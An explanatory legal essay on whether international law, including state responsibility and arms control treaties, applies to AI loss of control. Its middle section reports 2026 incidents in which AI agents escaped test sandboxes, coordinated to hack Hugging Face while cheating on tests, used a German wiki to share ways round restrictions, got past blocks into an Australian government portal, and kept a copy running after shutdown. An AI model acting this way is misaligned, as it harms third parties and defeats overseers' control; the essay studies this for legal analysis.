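# Loss of control over AI and the existing categories of international law

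## What loss of control means and what international law needs before it applies

Loss of control over artificial intelligence occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. International law, the body of rules that binds states in their dealings with one another, is relevant because a system that a company develops in one country can damage computers in another. However, its rules mostly address governments, while the leading AI developers are mostly private companies. Some lawyers argue that such harm fits none of the established branches of international law. They say that arms control assumes the wrongdoer is a state, human rights law assumes an identifiable victim, and economic law assumes a link to trade. Whether they are right depends on the treaties and judgments, on what one means by loss of control, and on what it takes for a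 legal rule to apply to it.

### Degrees of loss of control

Researchers have not settled on one definition of loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was advised by experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, confines the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is broader and covers any risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On a literal reading, a coding assistant that ignores an instruction already meets the European definition but falls far short of the other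 two.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify what loss of control means by looking at scenarios instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. They sorted these into three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

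A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One example is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Human extinction is a clear example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

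Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They draw the line between the two at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they take from a 2011 American assessment of national risks and adjust for inflation. They acknowledge that the line is rough. Because they use economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, an incident that causes little economic damage but is very hard to stop has no obvious place on the scale. The threshold also comes from American homeland security planning and has no standing in international law. If a runaway system shut down a neighbouring country's hospitals for a day at a cost of $50 million, the event would rank as a deviation, but the neighbouring government would still regard it as an injury.

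The degrees therefore describe how bad an event is. They don't settle whether any legal duty applies to it, but they do affect what kind of duty would be useful. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, recommends different legal obligations for each degree. This makes sense at the top of the scale, where only a duty that applies beforehand could matter because nobody can pay compensation after extinction.

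### Misalignment, misuse and ordinary malfunction

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It makes loss of control more likely, because a misaligned system may conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. But either can occur without the other. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the possible combinations in a four-cell table. In one cell, a developer notices that a misaligned system sometimes behaves badly and corrects it. In another, people can no longer control a system, but it continues to act in their interest.

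Loss of control can also happen without a misaligned system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes adversarial cases, where a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as when many systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Stix and colleagues also accept that a "pure malfunction" could cause a disaster.

Misuse differs from loss of control because a person directs the system towards harm and the system does roughly what that person wants. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk. Among malfunctions, they distinguish loss of control from reliability failures, such as a chatbot that invents a precedent for a legal brief. Reliability failures can be harmful, but people still control the system, since whoever notices the error can correct it or stop using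 the tool.

Loss of control can overlap with deliberate harm, since somebody could instruct a system to escape human control. Malware can also escape its makers' control. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which Sayapin uses as an illustration in *International Law for a Fragile World*, first struck Ukrainian infrastructure and then spread to shipping and pharmaceutical companies around the world. But investigators of NotPetya can look for a person who meant to do harm, whereas after a loss of control over AI there may be no such person.

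### A running example

Suppose a private developer in State A trains an AI system and runs it in a closed test environment. The system escapes, reaches computers in State B and damages services there, such as a hospital network and a port's booking system. Nobody at the company intended this, and nobody in State A's government ordered it. If the developer shuts the system down within the hour, the event is a deviation. If the system has copied itself onto servers whose administrators can no longer log in, and clearing them takes weeks and a lot of money, it is bounded loss of control. The second case is the one to keep in mind because it is the harder test for the law.

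*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises much of the literature for never establishing what control is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and is always relative to somebody. In the example, the developer in State A has lost control of its system, and the hospital managers in State B have lost control of their hospital. State B would complain about what happened to the hospital, but any fault on State A's side lies earlier, in what it allowed to happen on its own territory.

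In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Later that year there were incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control, so the example is now less hypothetical than it was then.

The absence of intention may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) warns that a legal test that depends on someone's state of mind may require information that does not exist once automated systems make the decisions. It says international law increasingly relies on objective criteria for that reason.

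### How international law is made, and what each source can prove

The world has no legislature, so a lawyer who asserts that a state has a duty must show where the duty comes from. Lawyers usually start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. Under Article 38, the Court applies treaties, custom and general principles of law, and uses judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars as "subsidiary means" for working out what the rules are. Crawford writes in *The sources of international law* that a proposed rule may count as law if at least one of the recognised sources supports it.

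A treaty proves what its parties agreed to, but it binds only them. If State A has joined no treaty that covers AI accidents, State B can rely on a treaty rule against it only if that rule is also customary international law. In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, identifies three ways a treaty rule can be custom. The treaty may have recorded an existing custom, settled one that was still forming, or led states to develop a general practice based on it. The same clause in several treaties suggests a custom but does not necessarily prove one.

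Custom matters most for a new technology because it can bind states that have signed no treaty. It requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*), and each element needs its own evidence. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Statutes, diplomatic letters, decisions of national courts and sometimes even inaction can count towards it, but the conduct of private companies cannot. If every leading developer adopted the same containment procedure, no custom would follow. If many governments required that procedure by statute, that would establish a practice, but it would become custom only if they acted from a sense of legal right or obligation. Acceptance as law is the harder element to show because governments have plenty of domestic reasons to regulate AI.

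A state can also exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. Only a few states host the leading AI developers, so an objection from any of them would put much of the activity beyond the rule's reach, whereas one objector makes little difference with most subjects.

General principles are ideas that national legal systems share, for example that whoever breaks an obligation must repair the damage. They help courts fill gaps in the law, but they are too broad to establish a detailed duty, such as a duty to inspect a laboratory's test environment.

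Judicial decisions carry more weight in practice than the phrase "subsidiary means" suggests. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to that case, so a ruling about pollution in a shared river does not settle a dispute between State A and State B. But lawyers cite such rulings as evidence of what custom requires of every state. The Peace Palace Library in The Hague cautions in its research guide that there is no international supreme court and that no overarching rules govern how international courts relate to one another. Scholarly writing has the same subsidiary rank and usually less influence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI. Such writing can gather evidence for a duty, but it cannot substitute for state practice where none exists.

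Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice does not list UN General Assembly resolutions or AI summit declarations among the sources of international law. According to the International Law Commission, a resolution of an international organisation or conference cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may be evidence that one exists or help one develop.

### Duties, breaches and specialised regimes

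International lawyers separate primary rules, which set duties, from secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken a duty and what follows. The main statement of the secondary rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty. *Introduction and Overview*, by Bodansky and Crook, recounts that the General Assembly commended them to governments and left open whether states would ever adopt them formally. The general commentary in the United Nations' *Responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2013) explains that the articles leave the content of obligations, on AI or any other subject, to the primary rules.

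Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations. Neither condition includes intention, which matters only when the particular primary rule requires it.

Because a state can be responsible for an omission as well as an act, State B has two possible claims. It could try to attribute the escaped system's conduct to State A, which is difficult when the developer is private. Or it could complain that State A failed to supervise the developer. Attribution is then easy because the failure is the government's own, but State B must identify a primary rule that obliged State A to act. The most likely candidate is the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which requires due diligence, meaning reasonable care. If no such rule covers the case, there is no breach to which the law of state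 responsibility can apply.

A second distinction is between specialised regimes and general international law. A specialised regime is a body of treaties and institutions for one subject, such as arms control, human rights or trade, often with its own complaints procedures. General international law consists of the rules, mostly customary, that bind all states whatever the subject. The textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains that the general rules on responsibility apply to the breach of any international obligation, although a regime's own rules generally prevail where the two conflict. Where a regime has no rule on a matter, there is no conflict and the general rules still apply. For example, a trade treaty that does not mention runaway software does not permit State A to let such software cross the border.

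### Four questions and two versions of the claim

For any rule that might cover the running example, we need to know who owes the duty and to whom, what triggers it, and who may complain of a breach.

The duty will usually fall on State A, because few rules of international law bind a company directly. State A may owe that duty to State B alone, to individuals, or to all states together. The trigger might be actual damage, a serious risk of damage, or the government's knowledge of that risk, and the choice matters greatly. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem" in which it may be hard to say when control was lost, so a rule that requires visible damage could apply very late.

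Only states may be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so the hospital in State B would depend on its government to bring a case. That government can proceed only if State A has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some form. This need for consent is common throughout international law and can make a duty difficult to enforce, but it does not mean that no duty exists.

The claim that loss of control falls outside the existing categories has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no rule of international law applies to loss of control, so State A owes State B nothing when the system escapes. The weak version is that general rules apply, but states have not created a specialised regime for it with its own definitions, inspections and complaint procedures.

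The arguments for the claim often support only the weak version, even when they sound like the strong one. Sayapin, a professor of law at KIMEP University in Almaty, comes close to the strong version when he writes that international law "remains structured around actors, while technological risk arises from systems". Yet he also accepts that responsibility "persists in doctrine", and he proposes extending an existing rule, due diligence, into a continuous duty to anticipate risk. The familiar list of arms control, human rights and economic law also fails to establish the strong version. Even if none of these specialised regimes could help State B, the list leaves out general international law.

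If customary law requires State A to take reasonable care over private developers on its territory, that duty alone would disprove the strong version of the claim. The weak version would be false only if some existing regime fit the escaped system.

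## What happened when AI agents acted outside their developers' control in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into or tampered with other people's computers without being told to. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The best documented case involved two American companies, and the one closest to the running example took place on an Australian government server.

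### Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, running them with reduced safeguards inside closed test environments. Some agents got out, reached the internet and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to the agents cheating by searching for answers to test problems they could not solve. They obtained some private data and internal credentials, but none of it improved their scores.

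A separate investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 1,206 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages, and that more than 700 of them took part in the attack (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, the company first suspected a deliberate attack by a leading AI lab, presumably a Chinese one. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). A government ministry in the same position might have spent those days preparing to accuse the wrong country.

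No foreign state had an obvious complaint. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, describes an American model hacking an American company. But the agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider, and into a user's account at another service. In September, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least a dozen more websites, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

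OpenAI says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and then restarted the tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

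These admissions matter for any duty of reasonable care because they suggest that ordinary precautions could have prevented the harm. But they concern what OpenAI knew, whereas an international duty would fall on the United States. The warnings inside the company do not prove that anyone in the American government had heard of them.

### The German wiki

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter (Reuters, 4 September), describes an earlier episode. Researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. From May onwards the agents had used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began to delete pages in June, the agents created backup copies. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another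 Victim Website* puts the total at 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months.

The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through their usernames, public server logs and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had known for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode, which it described as a misalignment incident, only after Reuters had published.

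Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes that. It also denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation, although four people told Reuters that efforts to widen the inquiry had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

The wiki case crossed a border, but a moderator's lost time and a cluttered website are a weak basis for a claim by one state against another. The duty to prevent covers only significant harm, and this harm probably does not qualify.

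### The Australian government portal

The Australian case is more serious. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia administers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. In ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), he said the agent had repeatedly run into blocks, found ways around them, reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. ABC News described the breach as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

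OpenAI conceded that its models "took actions we did not intend". It said they had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that it had found no evidence that they had accessed patient records. Albanese called the portal's contents non-sensitive, but Smalley and Greig (2026) say in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that it contained private information. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach.

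This case has the main features of the running example, and there is no sign that the American government ordered the intrusion. At least one government has now suffered cross-border harm without a state behind it. Whether the intrusion also violated Australian sovereignty is a separate legal question.

The sharpest disagreement was over the delay. OpenAI found the breach in August and told Australian officials on 10 September. It says it was validating the facts in the meantime. Albanese said that this had taken "way too long". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later accepted that it should have handled its response better, and apologised. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), had already published a notice on 24 July about the dangers that the Hugging Face case had revealed. This was five weeks after the agent entered the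 Medicare portal and almost seven weeks before OpenAI told the government. A right to complain about damage was of little use to Australia until it knew about the breach.

### Other developers, and tests run by governments

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, two other American companies, Anthropic and Meta, revealed that their agents had also hacked companies. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* attributes these breaches to the agents mistakenly having internet access during tests that were supposed to run without it. Anthropic acknowledged that an early version of its model Claude had hacked three companies, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Meta said it was investigating.

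Private companies ran all of these tests, but governments test AI models too. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, evaluates how well models can sustain long cyber operations, and OpenAI cites its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent escaped from a government's own test and did damage abroad, the injured state would not face the same argument about whether a private company's conduct counts as a state's, because a public body would have started the system.

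### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists and officials often call these agents "rogue". In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that the word hides decisions people made. OpenAI set the goals, loosened its rules for certain workloads and resumed testing after it had found a serious compromise of its own systems. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible, and they warn that an inquiry into why the model misbehaved could supply the company with a defence. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, likewise told Muncaster that "the AI didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails".

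Others think this leaves out that the agents were not simply carrying out orders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agents were clearly not supposed to break into an outside business. OpenAI's logs support him. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and a few declined to take part.

Both sides can be right, because Hobbhahn is talking about what the agents had instructions to do, while Nguyen and colleagues are talking about what the company could have prevented. OpenAI's own figures support Nguyen and colleagues. In an evaluation it built afterwards, the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

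The choice of word matters to State B if it complains that State A failed to supervise a developer. State A has a good defence if nobody could have foreseen the escape, but a much weaker one if there is a record of ignored alerts that a competent regulator would have asked to see. The description that Nguyen and colleagues prefer, which they propose for American investigations, would therefore also help a foreign government.

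I think a sceptical reader may conclude that they go too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled.

According to OpenAI's own timeline, its alarm went off on 19 July. The company shut down the research models on 23 July and on 29 July found a last copy still running, so people took ten days to regain control.

These events look like deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, since no published account suggests damage close to $1.4 billion. OpenAI treats the Hugging Face case as a warning that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. California's attorney general uses the term "loss of control" more broadly.

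### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

Most of the official response came from American authorities acting under American law. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (the federal consumer protection agency), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Alabama's attorney general called the hack an "AI lab leak" (The Irish Times, *Report finds 700 'rogue' OpenAI agents worked together on hack*, 2026). On 29 September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

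California filed its own suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which made it a public nuisance under state law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it publicly reported 27 such incidents. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state is seeking, among other things, a court order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

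These allegations are unproven. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

A judgment against OpenAI would be American state practice, but California is suing under its own law. Even if California won on every claim, the judgment would not establish that the United States owes Australia anything.

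### No known claim by one state against another

Australia complained to OpenAI. Albanese told reporters that he had spoken to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, "to express Australia's extreme concern", and he called the situation "obviously unacceptable". *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* (Combs, 2026) reports a threat of legal action against the company. In the remarks that ABC News published, Albanese did not accuse the United States of breaching a duty or use terms from international law.

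OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). This resembled what one government might offer another, since a state that breaches international law may have to apologise and compensate. Here a private company made the offer, and the question of what its host state owed did not have to come up.

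Members of the European Parliament called on the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, to "use its new powers" instead of letting companies report on themselves (Benton 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*). This appeal too concerned the regulation of companies, and the members who made it do not speak for Germany. The Reuters report that revealed the episode included no comment from the German government.

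The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem reviewed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in *Two nodes of interaction*, published on EJIL: Talk! on 2 October 2026. She wrote that they had so far involved relations between companies, or between companies and governments, but that similar incidents might soon involve relations between states. Her post offers an expert's observation and does not survey diplomatic correspondence, which governments often keep private.

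This does not show that Australia or Germany thinks the United States had no duty to prevent the intrusions. The damage was small, and Australia was dealing with a company that could pay and wanted to repair the relationship. An injured government would have had a much stronger reason to turn to the host state if an escaped system had shut down hospitals for weeks and caused more damage than its developer could pay for, but none of the 2026 incidents was that serious.

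## Arms control treaties: do they assume a state wrongdoer?

Australia did not accuse the United States of breaking an arms control treaty after the Medicare intrusion. Such an accusation would have failed, mainly because an escaped AI system is not one of the weapons covered by the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, and because nobody meant to use it as one. Another possible explanation is that arms control assumes a state wrongdoer and OpenAI is a private company. The treaties support this only partly, since two of the three also oblige governments to restrain private actors.

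### The core duties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 best fits the claim that arms control treaties assume a state wrongdoer. It divides its parties into five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and everyone else. Under Article I, the five may not transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other parties may not make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory. Inspectors also visit privately owned power stations, but to check whether the government has kept its promise. No article requires a government to make it a crime for a company or a terrorist group to build a bomb.

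Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, no party may ever develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains a similar ban, expressly forbids use, and requires parties to destroy their stocks. Unlike the biological treaty, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

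### Duties to restrain private actors

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to the state itself, including through criminal law, and must apply that criminal law to its nationals abroad.

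In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway. If a sect did this today in a state that had never outlawed private production of nerve agents, that state would be in breach of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if no official had helped or known about it.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) extends this approach to nuclear weapons and to countries outside the treaties. The Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member. States may not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring or using such weapons, "in particular for terrorist purposes". According to a briefing by Chatham House, a London think tank, the resolution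 would mainly affect non-state actors, provided that states carried it out.

Paragraph 3 comes closest to what State B would want from State A. It requires states to account for dangerous items, to maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures" and to control their borders and exports. States must do this before anyone has tried to steal or misuse the items. A duty to make AI developers contain their systems would have much the same structure.

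The four instruments answer the four questions as follows.

| | Who owes the duty? | To whom? | What triggers it? | Who may complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | States, with different duties for the five nuclear-weapon states | The other parties | Transfer, manufacture or acquisition of a nuclear explosive device; nuclear material in peaceful use, for the duty to accept checks | The treaty has no complaints procedure, but the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council |
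| Biological Weapons Convention | Every party, for itself and for activities on its territory | The other parties | Work on agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification | Any party, to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Every party, for itself and for people and companies on its territory | The other parties | Work on toxic chemicals for a prohibited purpose | Any party, which may also request an inspection at short notice |
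| Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | Not specified | Non-state actors' access to the weapons; holding of related materials | The Security Council, which set up a committee to monitor compliance |

Some of these answers would suit State B. None of the triggers requires damage, so a state can complain before anyone is hurt. The complaining state also does not have to be a victim. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility gives disarmament treaties as an example of agreements in which each party's compliance depends on everyone else's, so a breach affects every party.

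The Biological Weapons Convention is less promising as a model for enforcement. Complaints under it go to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Those two countries host most of the leading AI developers, so a similar procedure for AI would let the states most likely to face complaints block action against themselves.

Only a state can breach an arms control treaty. If a private laboratory produces anthrax, it commits a crime under national law, but only its government can violate Article IV. In that sense, one could say that arms control treaties assume a state wrongdoer. But so do the general duty to prevent harm to other states and almost every other rule that might help State B, so this assumption cannot explain why arms control in particular fails to cover loss of control.

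### A defined object and, usually, a hostile purpose

The drafters of the biological and chemical weapons treaties faced a problem familiar in AI policy, that the same thing can be useful or deadly. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was also one of the first poison gases of the First World War. Botulinum toxin is a medicine in tiny doses. Banning a fixed list of substances would have crippled industry and medicine, and it would have missed any poison invented later.

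The general-purpose criterion defines a banned agent by its intended use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide inspections but do not limit the ban, so a shell filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon even though chlorine is on none of the lists. Because type and quantity must fit the purpose, a government cannot comply merely by declaring a peaceful one. It could not, for example, justify a tonne of botulinum toxin as a hospital's supply.

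An AI system in a company's test environment is neither a toxic chemical nor a biological agent, so the existing treaties do not apply to it. Even if states adopted a new treaty that used the same criterion to ban AI systems of any type that had no peaceful justification, the developer in State A could truthfully say that it built the system to write software and do research. The developer's purpose was peaceful both before and after the escape. Because the criterion depends on what people intend, it would not cover a misaligned system that is dangerous because it behaves in ways they did not intend.

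The criterion of type and quantity might help a little. A regulator could ask what peaceful purpose justifies the hacking skills that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would presumably answer that it has to measure a dangerous ability to guard against it. The biological treaty allows that kind of answer, since it lets states keep small amounts of dangerous agents for "protective" purposes. The criterion does not address whether the testing was careful enough.

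Carelessness has little bearing on whether a state has violated these treaties. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention because the plant was part of a weapons programme, and it would have been doing so even if the air filters had worked perfectly. If the same spores had leaked from a vaccine factory, the convention's article on weapons would not have applied. Later conferences of the parties asked governments to secure laboratories as part of their duties under Article IV, but they were concerned mostly with theft and unauthorised access. Alabama's attorney general called the Hugging Face hack a "lab leak". If it was one, the law on biological weapons is a poor model for it, because that law largely leaves leaks from peaceful laboratories to other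 rules.

The nuclear ban, by contrast, applies whatever the purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear state may not build one even to dig a canal. Purpose does not matter because the object is easy to define as any device that releases nuclear energy in an explosion. The materials that inspectors track are also easy to define, and inspectors can weigh and seal them. An arms control treaty therefore does not need to require a hostile purpose if it has a well-defined object, and some of the draft AI treaties take this approach.

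Resolution 1540 might require states to secure a narrow set of AI models. Its physical protection duty extends to "related materials", which it defines to include technology that appears on national control lists and could be used to design or produce the weapons. If State A had put certain AI models on its export control list because they could help someone design a pathogen, State B could argue that State A had to keep those models secure. The argument is untested and would work only for models with that ability. It also depends on State A's decision to list them, unless a multilateral treaty or export control arrangement already covers the technology.

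Disarmament officials have likewise tended to view civilian AI in terms of hostile use. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament office, discusses AI in armed forces and the diversion of civilian AI "for malicious purposes by States and non-State actors". It lists malfunction as a risk, but of military systems. A civilian system that escapes control without anyone intending harm does not fit easily under either military AI or malicious diversion.

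### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most obvious place to look for an arms control rule about AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 the treaty's parties set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a human operator (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

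In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the group's draft. A year later the number had grown to over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project that belongs to the campaign for a ban.

Parts of the draft read like rules against loss of control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) provides that states should be able to deactivate such weapons in good time and should limit where, for how long and against what the weapons operate. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning while operating. The word "should" makes these measures recommendations. Under another provision, however, states "must" take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons, or on territory,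 under their jurisdiction. That duty could reach private actors, even though the text is about warfare.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this wording may cover more than its drafters meant. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the final text requires only that they operate together. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because in a military network the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may vary from one attack to the next. Equipment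 that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted negotiations to start straight away. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for a binding treaty, although the ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

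Governments had to decide at the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on the opening day that both countries looked set to resist such talks. Decisions under the Convention require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, this had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate"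 and to the prohibitions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

The final wording is undisputed, however. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The result creates no duty for State A and gives a government that dislikes binding rules another chance to refuse them in 2028.

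### What a rule on human control over weapons would leave out

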